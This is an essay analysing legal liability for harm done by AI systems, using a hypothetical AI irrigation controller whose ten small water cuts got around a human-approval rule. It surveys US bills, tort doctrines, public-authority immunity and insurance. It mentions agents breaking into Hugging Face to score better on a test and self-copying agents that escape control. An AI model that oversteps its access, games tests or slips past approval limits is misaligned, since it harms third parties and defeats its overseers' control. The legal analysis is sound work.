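Suppose a way of testing models has a 1 percent chance each year of an accident costing 10 million, and a 0.01 percent chance of a catastrophe costing 100 billion. The company could pay at most 10 billion, so it has no financial reason to worry about the other 90 billion, which is an expected cost of 9 million a year. To make the company take account of that cost, a court would have to collect 900 million after the smaller accident, because such accidents happen on average only once in a hundred years.

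That is 90 times the actual damage. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten times the compensation or more would be constitutional. The 200 million dollars in the Benavides case was less than five times Tesla's share of the compensation. American courts also normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, whereas Weil would allow them against a company that had done nothing reckless.

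A more basic difficulty with his proposal is that somebody has to come up with the 0.01 percent figure. A judge can use accident records to estimate how often irrigation systems fail, but there are no records for a catastrophe that has never happened. Two honest experts might give figures that differ by a factor of a thousand, and the award would vary just as much. Still, the present practice of charging nothing for the risk amounts to assuming it is zero, which is hard to defend after a serious near miss.

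### The Trump administration's argument

Eastland reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks have argued for relying on existing liability law instead of new rules. According to Stanciuc, Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety was that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". President Trump has said the Justice Department should also step in if models get out of hand.

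The advantages of this approach are that nobody has to write detailed safety rules for models that will be out of date in a year, and that a company with a safe product avoids most of the cost. But Bessent's sentence describes strict liability, while existing American law mostly requires proof of negligence or a defect. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security told Eastland it is still unsettled whether AI companies are legally responsible for making their models secure, and whether users share responsibility for what they tell the models to do.

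On 9 October the administration's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, warned companies to disclose incidents immediately and to "remedy any and all harm". It did not say what would happen to a company that refused. Companies can't easily weigh a threat when they don't know the penalty, so if the administration is serious about Bessent's principle, it probably needs a statute.

### Bills in the United States

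Supporters of stricter liability have proposed several bills. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the *AI LEAD Act* in September 2025 to create a federal right to sue over AI products. In October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that the CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The draft SAFE AI Act combines liability for developers with government evaluators inside AI companies, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* in the newsletter Transformer (December 2026).

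The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, has written two model bills for legislators to copy. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) treats frontier AI development like other ultra-hazardous activities, but only when it causes a catastrophe. The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act* extends state product liability law to AI models and also covers smaller harms.

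Republican Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would instead limit developers' liability. According to the text on Congress.wiki, it would protect them from lawsuits over a product's errors when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, was using it to serve a client.

| Proposal | Who would be liable | For what | Main limits and defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI LEAD Act | Developers, and deployers who substantially modify or deliberately misuse a system | Careless design, poor warnings, broken promises about the product, dangerous defects | No strict liability for harm due solely to a substantial modification, and no duty to warn of obvious risks |
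| CLAIM Act draft | Developers | Harm that their agents do to third parties | Reasonable care is not a defence |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Developers | Actions by their models against third parties | Covers unintended actions |
| Catastrophic harm model bill | Developers of general models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion of property damage, or significant disruption of critical infrastructure | Deployers and users are exempt, and "the AI acted on its own" is not a defence |
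| Product liability model bill | Developers, distributors and deployers | Harm from a defective frontier model | A developer can escape by proving that somebody else's unforeseeable alteration caused the harm |
| RISE Act | Nobody new, since it protects developers | Errors while a professional uses the product for a client | Developers lose protection if they are reckless or fail to keep their documentation up to date |

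The AI LEAD Act would best cover the kind of loss the farmers suffered. Its definition of harm includes "financial or reputational injury", so lost farm income and relocation costs would count, unlike in Europe. The vendor and the developer both fit its broad definition of a developer. The farmers would still have to prove that a defect or a careless design was a proximate cause of their losses, which probably rules out compensation for the riot damage. Only individuals, groups of individuals and attorneys general could sue, so a company-owned farm might not be able to.

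The bill would also release the authority from the case, because a court would have to dismiss a deployer that had used the product as intended if the developer was in court and able to pay. The authority would be liable in the developer's place only if the developer was insolvent or beyond the court's reach. The farmers could presumably still sue the authority for ordinary negligence, because the bill overrides state law only where the two conflict.

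According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's section-by-section summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would apply to harm that happened before it became law. This provision could compensate existing victims, but it is hard to justify as a way of encouraging safety because companies cannot go back and take more care.

The catastrophic harm bill would probably not cover the water case. The total loss is 60 million, far below a billion, and most of it isn't property damage. The farmers' lawyers could argue that the cuts were a "significant disruption of critical infrastructure", but the gates and pumps followed the system's commands exactly.

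The Future of Life Institute's product liability bill fits much better. It is the only proposal here that would make the developer, the vendor and the authority jointly liable, so the farmers could collect from any of them that had helped to cause the loss. To decide whether a model was defective, a court would ask whether a person could have understood and overridden it in time. A stop button that nobody could use under realistic conditions, like the one the water authority's overseer had, would not be enough. Developers would also have to keep test results and logs for six years, and a court could hold missing records against them. But the bill leaves in place each state's limits on recovery for economic loss, so the farmers might prove a defect and still receive little.

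Lummis's bill is based on the assumption that a trained professional checks the machine's work. It would not protect the vendor in the water case, where no professional was making the decisions and the farmers were not a professional's clients. Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* reports that OpenAI endorsed an Illinois bill with broader protection, which would have protected AI companies from liability if they met some "very basic" transparency requirements. Transparency is useful to victims mainly because it helps them prove a claim, but under that bill they would have lost their claim against any company that met the requirements.

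### Innovation, control and open models

Critics say such liability would deprive the country of useful technology. Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI With New Legal and Regulatory* (2025) predicted that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Durbin had presented the AI LEAD Act as a way to protect children and adults who use chatbots. He said in *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims Against AI*, a statement from Senator Josh Hawley's office, that lawsuits would "force AI companies to develop their products with safety in mind".

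Both could be right about different products. If a developer raises its prices to cover the harm its model does, some customers will stop using it, which is the intended result when the model isn't worth the harm. But the benefits of a new technology often go to people who never pay the developer, like the downstream towns in the earlier example. A developer that pays for all the harm and collects only part of the benefit will hold back some worthwhile products. The case for strict liability is therefore stronger for systems that put strangers at great risk than for all software, so a threshold like the one in the catastrophic harm bill makes sense.

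A second objection is that developers do not control how customers use their models. In the water case the authority chose the goal and the 5-point rule. If only the vendor and developer have to pay, the authority has less reason to write a better rule. The vendor and developer could try to change that through their contracts, by charging more to customers who don't cap the total or by making the authority reimburse them for losses its settings caused. Both of the Future of Life Institute's bills would ban contracts that make customers reimburse a frontier developer. The ban would protect small firms from developers that push all the risk onto them, but it would also remove a way of making careless customers pay. Joint liability is a better answer if the court then divides the damages according to what each party controlled and knew, as the product liability bill requires.

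Open-weight models are the hardest case here too. The AI LEAD Act seems to exempt developers from liability when someone else has altered their model, but only if they neither authorised nor reasonably anticipated the change. Developers of open-weight models can all anticipate that some users will remove the safety limits, so this exemption may protect them very little. For five years after releasing a model's weights, a developer would be strictly liable under the catastrophic harm bill for foreseeable catastrophes involving any copy of the model or any model others derived from it.

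The developer did choose to release the weights, which nobody can reverse, and the five-year rule would make it think hard before doing so. Critics can reply that the developer would be paying for other people's crimes, and that a company with no assets in the United States could ignore the rule. The AI LEAD Act would at least require foreign developers to appoint somebody in the country whom victims could serve with a lawsuit. Even so, a strict American rule might do more to change who releases powerful open models than to reduce how many are released.

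### Treating the system as an employee

Vicarious liability makes an employer pay for what employees do wrong in the course of their jobs, because the employer profits from their work and can select, train and supervise them. It seems to suit AI agents that do an employee's work, since the company using them profits in the same way.

Software cannot break a legal duty because it has none. *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes giving agents duties of their own, so that courts could say that an agent had committed a wrong and make the people behind it pay. It argues that this is better than pretending a human had acted, because the pretence may hide important differences between people and machines. A Rhode Island bill addresses the related problem of intent. Under the bill, courts would presume that the AI had whatever mental state the law requires,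 though the defendant could rebut this, according to AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* (2025).

If the water system had the duties of a human manager, its ten cuts in a row would probably breach them, and the authority would have to pay for the dead trees. This would help the farmers most if the authority itself had taken every reasonable precaution, because the system's breach would be enough to make the authority liable. They would gain nothing if a careful manager would have made the same cuts in the same drought, so vicarious liability is narrower than the strict liability in Shavell's argument, which also covers harm from good decisions. The limits on pure economic loss would still apply.

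If an AI system is treated like an employee, a court must still decide who its employer is. In Mersey Docks v Coggins & Griffith (1946), a harbour board hired out a crane and its driver to another firm, and the driver carelessly injured a man. The firm could tell the driver what to lift but not how to work the crane, so the House of Lords held that the board was still his employer for this purpose and had to pay. The water authority likewise told the system what to achieve, while the developer and vendor had shaped how it did so. On this reasoning the developer and vendor would have to pay, although most people who compare AI systems to employees think of the deployer as the employer.

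An employer is also not liable for everything an employee does. In WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants (2020), an employee published the payroll data of nearly 100,000 colleagues. The UK Supreme Court ruled that the supermarket was not liable because he was pursuing a private vendetta, not his employer's business. By contrast, if OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face to do better on the test OpenAI had given them, a court that treated them as employees could easily find that they were doing their job, even if they did it badly.

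### Dogs, foxes and wolves

Animals may be a better comparison than employees, because the law has long held people liable for harm their animals do, regardless of whether the animal had any duties. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes a framework that Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard have modelled on medieval English law. The framework sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them.

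| | Somebody can answer for it | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Low risk** | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: an open model that thousands of people have copied and altered |
| **High risk** | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency patients or drives a car | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

One framework compares AI systems to dogs, foxes and wolves. Its Pomeranian is New York City's chatbot for business owners, which told users they could lawfully take a share of their workers' tips. The framework holds the city responsible for correcting that answer and compensating anyone it harmed, even though nobody at City Hall wrote it. Systems comparable to pit bulls also have owners who must pay, and they need closer regulation. People mostly tolerated foxes, and the framework would tolerate similar AI systems unless somebody released a malicious model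 deliberately or was extremely careless. It compares other systems to wolves, which medieval communities killed.

In this comparison, the water system is like a pit bull, so the authority that keeps it would have to pay for the harm it causes. The danger depends on what people connect a model to as well as on the model itself. A model that poses as little danger as a Pomeranian when it answers questions about planting dates could be dangerous when it controls the gates.

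The July break-in at Hugging Face, which Farrar presents as one version of the wolf problem, looks more like an escaped pit bull, since OpenAI identified the agents as its own within ten days and could switch them off. A true wolf would have nobody to identify it. Its victims would first have to ask "Which AI Did It?", the question that *How to Count AIs* puts at the start of any attempt to hold someone accountable. There might be no good answer, because agents can copy themselves, split and merge, and what looks like one agent may be many running on several models.

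Later animal law offers a partial solution that the medieval categories lack. Under England's Animals Act 1971, somebody who loses or abandons an animal remains its legal keeper until another person becomes one. A similar rule for AI would make the last person or company in control of a system liable for what it did after they lost control. This would suit an agent that had escaped from a laboratory, but it would work badly for open-weight models, because the first stranger to download a copy would become its keeper and the developer would no longer be liable for it. Lawmakers would need a separate rule for released models, such as the five-year one. Investigators would also still have to trace a system back to whoever last controlled it.

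## When a public authority runs the system

The claims considered so far treated the water authority much like a private company. But a public authority has power over people who cannot go elsewhere. A farmer who distrusts this one has no alternative, because it controls the district's only river. That seems a good reason to hold the authority to a higher standard than a company. In practice, the law often holds it to a lower one and sometimes bars claims against it altogether.

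The main argument for immunity is that governing involves choices that hurt somebody. In a drought, sending more water to one district leaves less for another, and a judge who hears only from the district that lost is badly placed to redo the allocation. Voters and ministers are supposed to judge such choices instead. This is a reasonable argument for immunity when officials actually made a choice, but it is harder to apply to the water case, because nobody at the authority chose to cut the district's water by 30 points.

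### The discretionary function exception

If the authority were a US federal agency, the farmers would have to sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946. It makes the government liable for its employees' carelessness roughly as a private person would be under state law. One exception bars claims based on a "discretionary function", even if the official abused the discretion.

Courts apply the exception in two steps, which come from *Berkovitz v. United States*, a 1988 U.S. Supreme Court case about a baby who caught polio from a vaccine.

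1. **Did the official have a choice?** If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed what to do, there was no discretion and the exception does not apply. The family in Berkovitz could sue over a claim that officials had released a batch of vaccine that failed the safety standards, because the rules gave them no power to do so.
2. **Was it a policy choice?** The exception protects only judgments about social, economic or political policy. A government driver who runs a red light has made a choice, but not one of that kind.

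The first step in the water case depends on the approval rule. No weekly cut was large enough to need approval, so nobody broke the rule. If the authority had capped the running total, the same cuts would have broken a mandatory rule and the exception would not apply. The authority's lawyers might therefore advise it to write its limits as loose guidance, even though the district needs binding ones.

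Most claims fail at the second step. In *United States v. Gaubert* (1991), a case about the federal takeover of a failing savings bank, the U.S. Supreme Court wrote that judges should ask whether an action is "susceptible to policy analysis", not what the official had in mind. Sisk (2025), in *Immunity for Imaginary Policy in Tort Claims Against the Federal Government*, argues that lower courts have read this phrase so broadly that it protects policies nobody adopted.

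His main example is a case about a mountain goat. For four years, staff at Olympic National Park in Washington State knew that a 370-pound goat was threatening hikers, and one manager warned in writing that somebody would get hurt. In 2010 the goat killed Robert Boardman. When his widow sued, government lawyers produced statements describing the goat as an iconic attraction for visitors. But the park classed mountain goats as an invasive species, and its manual allowed staff to eradicate such animals if they endangered the public. The government still won, because staff could have had a policy reason for keeping the goat. Sisk counted 78 cases of this kind, and the government won 69 of them.

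Can an allocation be an exercise of discretion if nobody decided on it? The government's best argument is that the authority adopted a policy of minimising economic loss, and that the ten cuts carried it out. The Gaubert court reasoned similarly about the daily decisions that followed from the takeover of the bank. The farmers could answer that the approval rule was also a policy. It required human approval for large cuts, and the ten small cuts defeated its purpose.

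The farmers could also rely on Sisk's reading of the statute, under which a claim is "based upon" a discretionary function only if a real policy judgment led to the harm. That seems right in principle, because the exception exists to stop judges from second-guessing policy judgments, and there is nothing to second-guess if nobody made one. But several appeals courts have said that it doesn't matter whether anyone deliberated, and the farmers would probably lose in those courts.

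Their chances would be better if the system had malfunctioned. In *Martin v. United States*, which the Supreme Court decided in June 2025, FBI agents had raided the wrong house. According to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Martin v. United States* (2025), the agent in charge blamed his personal GPS device. The justices left the lower court to decide whether the exception protects that mistake, but Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote separately that there is "reason to think" it may not (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Martin v. United States (2025)*). A faulty sensor that closed the wrong gate would be a similar error, but the water system did what the authority had set it up to do.

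Even a claim against the government over harm from unrest can succeed if officials ignored a mandatory procedure. The Congressional Research Service's *North Dakota v. United States* (2024) describes the state's suit over how the Army Corps of Engineers handled federal land during the Dakota Access Pipeline protests of 2016 and 2017. In April 2025 a federal judge awarded North Dakota nearly $28 million after finding that the Corps had not followed its own permit procedure for gatherings on that land.

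### Wivenhoe Dam

The closest precedent for the water case is a flood involving a dam run by human engineers. In January 2011, after days of heavy rain, the operators of Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland had to release a large volume of water at once to protect the dam. Much of Brisbane and Ipswich flooded. The releases made up 39 to 51 percent of the peak flow at a measuring point just upstream of the urban area. The owner of a sports shop led a class action on behalf of about 6,500 people and businesses, who argued that the engineers should have started releasing water days earlier.

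In *Rodriguez & Sons Pty Ltd v Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority* (2019), the NSW Supreme Court found for the flood victims. The judge held the four flood engineers to the standard of a "reasonably competent flood engineer" and found that all of them had fallen below it. Their manual required them to use rainfall forecasts and to put protecting urban areas ahead of keeping rural bridges open. The judge found that they had done neither properly. Because he considered these "systemic failures to apply the Manual that they had drafted", he made no allowance for the pressure they were under.

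To prove causation, the victims' expert simulated how a competent engineer would have managed the same storm. A model of the river then showed that the shop would have stayed dry. Engineers could do the same kind of rerun with the water system. It proved much more here than it would in a case about families, whose behavior can't be calculated from physical laws the way the movement of water can.

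The judge held each employer liable for its own engineers. He assigned 50 percent of the liability to Seqwater, which owned the dam; 30 percent to SunWater, a contractor that supplied the senior engineer; and 20 percent to the State of Queensland. SunWater and the state settled in early 2021. Maurice Blackburn, the victims' law firm, puts the settlement for their combined half at A$440 million, or roughly A$68,000 per claimant before costs. The last payments went out in September 2024, more than 13 years after the flood.

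Seqwater won its appeal. In *Queensland Bulk Water Supply Authority t/as Seqwater v Rodriguez & Sons* (2021), the NSW Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had used the wrong standard. A Queensland statute makes a public authority liable only for conduct so unreasonable that no authority with its functions could properly consider it reasonable. The court used a scale of four kinds of conduct to explain how this standard differs from the one the trial judge applied.

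| Conduct | Ordinary defendant | Public authority in Queensland |
|---|---|---|
| The right course, although harm was foreseeable | Not liable | Not liable |
| An error of judgment that was not unreasonable | Not liable | Not liable |
| Something a reasonable person taking precautions would not have done | Liable | Not liable |
| Something nobody in that position could consider reasonable | Liable | Liable |

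Besides the lower standard, Seqwater won because the appeal judges rejected the trial judge's reading of the manual. He had read it as telling the engineers to predict the dam's level as if they were releasing no water. Without that assumption, most of his findings of carelessness lost their basis. The appeal judges added that departing from the manual would not by itself have made Seqwater liable. InDaily Queensland's *Dam devastation* (2022) reports that Australia's High Court refused to hear a further challenge in April 2022.

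The flood victims therefore received A$440 million from the two bodies that settled and nothing from the dam's owner, which the trial judge had considered as responsible as the other two combined. Nobody sued the engineers personally.

The case would help the farmers establish a duty of care. The trial judge held that the engineers owed one to thousands of people downstream, because the engineers controlled the flow and the people in its path could not protect themselves. Seqwater dropped its challenge to that finding before the appeal. The standard of care would make it harder for the farmers to prove a breach. Failing to cap the total, when an alarm would have cost 10,000 a year, belongs in the third row of the table. To move it to the fourth, the farmers would have to show that no water authority could properly have relied on a limit on each change. Such limits are common and look sensible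 until somebody adds up the changes, so the farmers would probably lose under Queensland's rule.

### When the government has to pay without being at fault

The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the government to take private property for public use without "just compensation". A claimant does not have to prove carelessness. The discretionary function exception is no defence, because the claim does not depend on the Federal Tort Claims Act.

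*Arkansas Game and Fish Commission v. United States*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided in 2012, concerned flooding caused by an Army Corps of Engineers dam. Every year from 1993 to 2000, the Corps made a separate decision to depart from its water-release plan so that farmers would have longer to harvest. The slower autumn releases extended flooding into the growing season in a state-owned forest 115 miles downstream. The river there stood at six feet or more for about 91 days of each growing season, up from 65. After several years the roots were so weak that a moderate drought killed the trees, and the state lost more than 18 million board feet of timber. The trial court found that six years of flooding had done far more than six times the damage of one year.

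An appeals court had ruled that flooding counts as a taking only if it is permanent or certain to recur. The Supreme Court rejected that rule without deciding whether this flooding was a taking. It told the appeals court to weigh several factors, and the appeals court later upheld the $5.7 million award.

| Factor | The Arkansas forest | The water case |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | Extra flooding for six years | Ten weeks of cuts, though dead fruit trees take years to replace |
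| Did the government intend or foresee the harm? | The state had complained repeatedly | Nobody intended it, but the running total would have revealed it |
| Character of the land | Floodplain forest, with no earlier flooding like this | Farmland that depends on irrigation |
| Owner's reasonable expectations | The old release plan had sustained the forest for decades | Farmers planted on the strength of the old allocation |
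| Severity | Much of the forest died | The district lost 30 points of its water |

This case is the farmers' best precedent in one respect, because the court treated a series of modest, separate departures as one injury. The farmers would want a court to treat ten cuts of 3 points the same way. It also doesn't matter that nobody decided on the total. The farmers would base their claim on the authority's closing of the gates and would not mention the missing cap, because American courts have refused to treat a mere failure to act as a taking.

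Recent cases about Houston extend the principle. The Corps had built two dams to protect the city but bought only part of the land that a severe storm would flood behind them, reasoning that the savings would exceed the probable damage. Hurricane Harvey flooded the rest in 2017. The Federal Circuit held in *Ablan v. United States* (2025) that the flooding was a taking. It wrote that the government had "allocated the location of water between private citizens", helping some and harming others. That could also describe the water system. In July 2026 the government obtained more time to ask the Supreme Court to review the ruling, according to the docket in *United States v. Christina Banker* (2026). Lee (2026) reports in *Army Corps made Texas flooding damage worse, federal judge says* that in April a trial judge also found a taking where the Corps released water onto homes below the dams.

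All these owners had too much water on their land, whereas the farmers complain that the authority withheld water. The farmers would first need a legal right to that water. They would then face a dispute over whether taking it away is a "physical" taking, like flooding a field, or a "regulatory" one, like restricting how an owner may use it. Regulatory claims are much harder to win, because courts weigh the loss against the purpose of the restriction and usually require a severe loss of value. In 2025 the Federal Circuit treated a limit on a California district's diversion of river water as regulatory. The Supreme Court declined to hear the district's appeal in March 2026, according to Fed Circuit Blog's *United Water Conservation District v. United States*.

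Just compensation also covers less than the farmers lost. The judges in Ablan upheld payment for damaged belongings but refused it for a landlord's lost rent and for the cost of living elsewhere during repairs. They noted that farmers whose land is flooded can recover the value of destroyed crops, but not the income they expected from seed they hadn't yet planted. On that basis, the farmers might recover money for dead trees and reduced land value, but the migrants would have to bear the 10 million in relocation costs.

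### Cancelling the decision

In judicial review, a court checks whether a public body stayed within its legal powers. The farmers would not need to prove negligence, and they could ask the court to set the cuts aside.

The first question may be who made the decision. When a legislature gives a power to a particular body, that body normally cannot hand it to somebody else without permission. English courts have allowed officials to use their minister's powers since Carltona v Commissioners of Works (1943), because the minister answers to Parliament for what they do. This reasoning probably does not extend to software. Some Australian statutes avoid the problem by treating a computer's decision as the responsible official's own. Without such a provision, the authority would have to argue that the system was only a tool for applying the authority's policy. That argument is convincing for a program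 that applies a fixed formula, but less so for one that compares several districts and chooses one.

The farmers should be careful how they put this argument. In Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation (2018), an Australian taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that appeared to waive interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. An official had entered the details into a template without checking the letter it produced. Two of the three judges held that there had been no decision, because a decision requires a mental process and nobody had gone through one. The third judge objected that the law has to adapt as machines take over more of this work. On the majority's view, the letter did not bind the tax office. If a court applied that view to the water case, the authority might argue that there was no decision to review.

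The farmers' strongest argument is the lack of reasons. English law has no general duty to give reasons, but fairness often requires them when a decision affects somebody seriously. American courts judge a federal agency's action by the reasons the agency gave for it, and do not accept better ones that its lawyers think of later. Sisk points out that under the discretionary function exception, by contrast, an invented reason is enough. An authority that cannot explain why its system chose this district could therefore lose in judicial review and still defeat a claim for damages.

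Winning might not bring the farmers much. The court could cancel the cuts and order the authority to decide again, but by then the season would be over and the water would have gone elsewhere. English courts do not award damages merely because a decision was unlawful. Similarly, the judges in the Wivenhoe appeal quoted an earlier Australian ruling that exceeding a power is not in itself negligence. Review would have been most useful in the third or fourth week, when a judge could still have ordered the authority to restore deliveries, but the farmers would have had to spot the pattern before the authority did.

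### Robodebt

Two scandals show who has answered for the harm when a government's automated process hurt large numbers of people. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering overpaid welfare benefits, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office had only their annual earnings. The scheme divided the annual figure by 26 and treated the result as their income in every fortnight.

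Suppose a woman earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, lost her job, and correctly claimed benefits in the second half. The scheme spread her earnings evenly over the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight, although she had earned nothing in 13 of those fortnights, and required her to repay benefits. She then had to disprove the debt, perhaps with payslips several years old.

Between 2015 and 2019 the government wrongly claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected A$751 million of it. Some tribunal members ruled as early as 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish those rulings, so each one helped only the person who brought the case. The scheme collapsed in November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt it had claimed from Deanna Amato was unlawful.

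In a class action settlement that a court approved in 2021, the government agreed to refund what it had collected, cancel the remaining debts and pay an additional A$112 million, less than A$300 per person. A royal commission, a public inquiry that can compel evidence, reported in July 2023. The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". She found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the legislation. That evidence allowed the victims to reopen their claim and allege that officials had known the scheme was unlawful. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million, or about A$1,000 each.

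Individual officials faced much lighter consequences. In 2024 the public service commissioner found that 12 current and former officials, including two heads of department, had broken the code of conduct 97 times. Those who still worked in the service received reprimands, fines or demotions. Kathryn Campbell, who had run the department responsible for the scheme, had resigned from a later post in 2023. Holmes referred six people to the national anti-corruption commission, which decided in 2024 not to investigate but reversed that decision in February 2025.

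Robodebt shows the danger of tying accountability too closely to how advanced a system is. Anyone who knew basic arithmetic could have explained each demand, but the government still took years to admit the error. The victims needed somebody with the power to make officials produce their documents.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, often because of small mistakes such as a missing signature. It then reclaimed the whole year's benefits, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs, and many of those affected had migrant backgrounds.

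From 2013 a learning system scored applications for risk, partly on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and staff examined those with the highest scores. But officials, not the system, read the law to mean that a family should lose its whole benefit over a small error, and the country's highest administrative court accepted that reading until October 2019. Parents who asked a judge to review the decision, as the law expects, mostly lost.

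*Unprecedented Injustice*, the report of a parliamentary inquiry published in December 2020, blamed ministers, officials, parliament and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's whole cabinet resigned in January 2021, but Rutte stayed on as caretaker, won the election two months later and led the next government. Prosecutors decided against a criminal investigation. The data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million in 2021 for its use of nationality data and €3.7 million in 2022 over a blacklist of suspected fraudsters. Because the tax authority is itself part of the state, the money stayed within the state.

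The government promised each wronged parent at least €30,000. By 2025 it had recognised about 40,000 of them, so the minimum payments alone come to €1.2 billion. Some families were still waiting for officials to settle their full losses.

In both countries taxpayers paid nearly all the money, and the public learned what had happened mainly from inquiries that politicians had decided to set up. The farmers in the water case might not get an inquiry, because their district has only 30,000 people, a fifth of whom have left, whereas Robodebt affected voters in every constituency. The farmers also have no letter demanding money to point to, as the Dutch and Australian victims did, because they simply received a little less water each week.

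### If the river crosses a border

If the same thing happened to a farming district downstream in a neighbouring country, its farmers would have a hard time suing a foreign government, but their own government could make a claim under international law.

Under articles that the International Law Commission, a body of legal experts at the United Nations, completed in 2001, a state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Whatever a state body does in its official capacity counts as the state's conduct, even if the body exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The same applies to a private company that exercises governmental powers. The articles set no general requirement of intention or fault. The upstream state therefore could not excuse itself by arguing that nobody ordered the cuts, even if the system had exceeded its limits.

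Fault still matters between states because the obligation to prevent harm is a duty to take care. The UN Watercourses Convention of 1997 requires states to use a shared river equitably and to "take all appropriate measures" to prevent significant harm to the other states along it. Many important river states have not joined the convention, but the duty to prevent significant harm also binds them as customary law. Harm alone does not breach this duty, so the two governments would argue about the missing cap, much as the farmers and the authority would at home.

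A state that breaches its obligations must stop the breach and make full reparation. If it cannot restore the earlier situation, it owes compensation. Tribunals have awarded compensation sparingly. In the Pulp Mills case (2010), the International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had approved two mills on a shared river without properly notifying Argentina, and held that this finding was a sufficient remedy. In 2018 the court ordered Nicaragua to pay Costa Rica about $379,000 for damaging a wetland beside the San Juan River. Costa Rica had asked for about $6.7 million. The court can hear a case only if both governments have accepted its jurisdiction, and any money goes to the claimant state, which may or may not pass it on to farmers.

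The duty to notify may protect the farmers better than compensation would. Under the convention, a state must warn its neighbours before it carries out a planned measure that may harm them significantly. A single cut of 3 points probably would not meet that test, but putting the system in charge of the gates could. The neighbours would then learn about the 5-point rule, and could ask about the total, before the first cut.

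## Insurance, compensation funds and legal personhood for AI

Winning a lawsuit does little for the victims if the defendant can't pay the damages. Suppose a court finds the vendor of the water system liable for the full 60 million. The vendor has 10 million in assets and an insurance policy that pays up to 5 million. The victims collect 15 million, the company goes bankrupt, and 45 million remains unpaid.

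The shortage of money also makes the vendor less careful beforehand. As Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), somebody who owns $30,000 treats a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. The vendor and its insurer can lose 15 million at most, so the vendor takes care as if the loss were a quarter of its size. This assumes the insurer charges more when the vendor is careless. If it doesn't, only the vendor's own 10 million is at stake, and the fraction falls to a sixth.

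Suppose the vendor has to decide whether to pay for the yearly review of cumulative cuts, which costs 0.2 million and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 percent to 1 percent. The table gives the vendor's expected cost per year in millions.

| The vendor's position | Without the review | With the review | Does it pay for the review? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, can pay 60 million | 1.2 | 0.8 | Yes |
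| Strict liability, can pay 15 million | 0.3 | 0.35 | No |
| Negligence, can pay 15 million | 0.3 | 0.2 | Yes |

Negligence does better in the last row because a vendor that pays for the review owes nothing if a disaster happens anyway. Shavell makes this point in general terms, and it weakens the case for strict liability against small companies, since strict liability needs a defendant who can pay or someone else who will cover the damages.

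### Finding somebody who can pay

When several wrongdoers cause the same harm, many legal systems make each of them liable for all of it, a rule called joint and several liability. The victim can collect everything from whichever defendant has money, and that defendant can then try to recover the others' shares. Suppose a court assigns 40 percent of the 60 million, or 24 million, to the vendor and the rest to the water authority, but the vendor can pay only 15 million. Under joint and several liability, the authority has to cover the missing 9 million. If each defendant owes only its own share, the victims don't receive that 9 million.

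The rule can be hard on a rich defendant who did little wrong. In Walt Disney World v. Wood (1987), a woman was injured on a ride with small racing cars when her fiancé rammed her car from behind. A jury put 85 percent of the fault on him, 14 percent on her and 1 percent on Disney, and Florida's Supreme Court let her collect 86 percent of her damages from Disney. Florida has since abolished the rule for most negligence cases, so Tesla owed only its 33 percent share in the Benavides case. But when a wrongdoer can't pay, somebody else has to bear the loss, and it seems fairer for that to be a party that was partly at fault than a victim who wasn't. The rule doesn't help if the authority is immune, because there may be nobody else who is liable.

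Lawmakers could instead require the vendor to insure itself for the full 60 million, much as they require drivers to carry insurance. A fair premium would be 1.2 million a year without the review and 0.6 million with it, so the vendor would save money by paying for the review. It would probably not buy that much cover voluntarily, because five sixths of the premium would cover losses it would otherwise escape through bankruptcy.

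Compulsory insurance improves care only if the insurer can check what the vendor does. Otherwise, the premium stays the same whatever precautions the vendor takes, and a fully insured vendor may take less care than one with its own 10 million at risk. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, compares compulsory insurance with requiring companies to own a minimum amount before they start. Such a requirement keeps out firms that could have paid for the expected harm. A vendor with 10 million could perhaps pay a premium of 0.6 million a year, but a rule that it must own 60 million would shut it out of the market.

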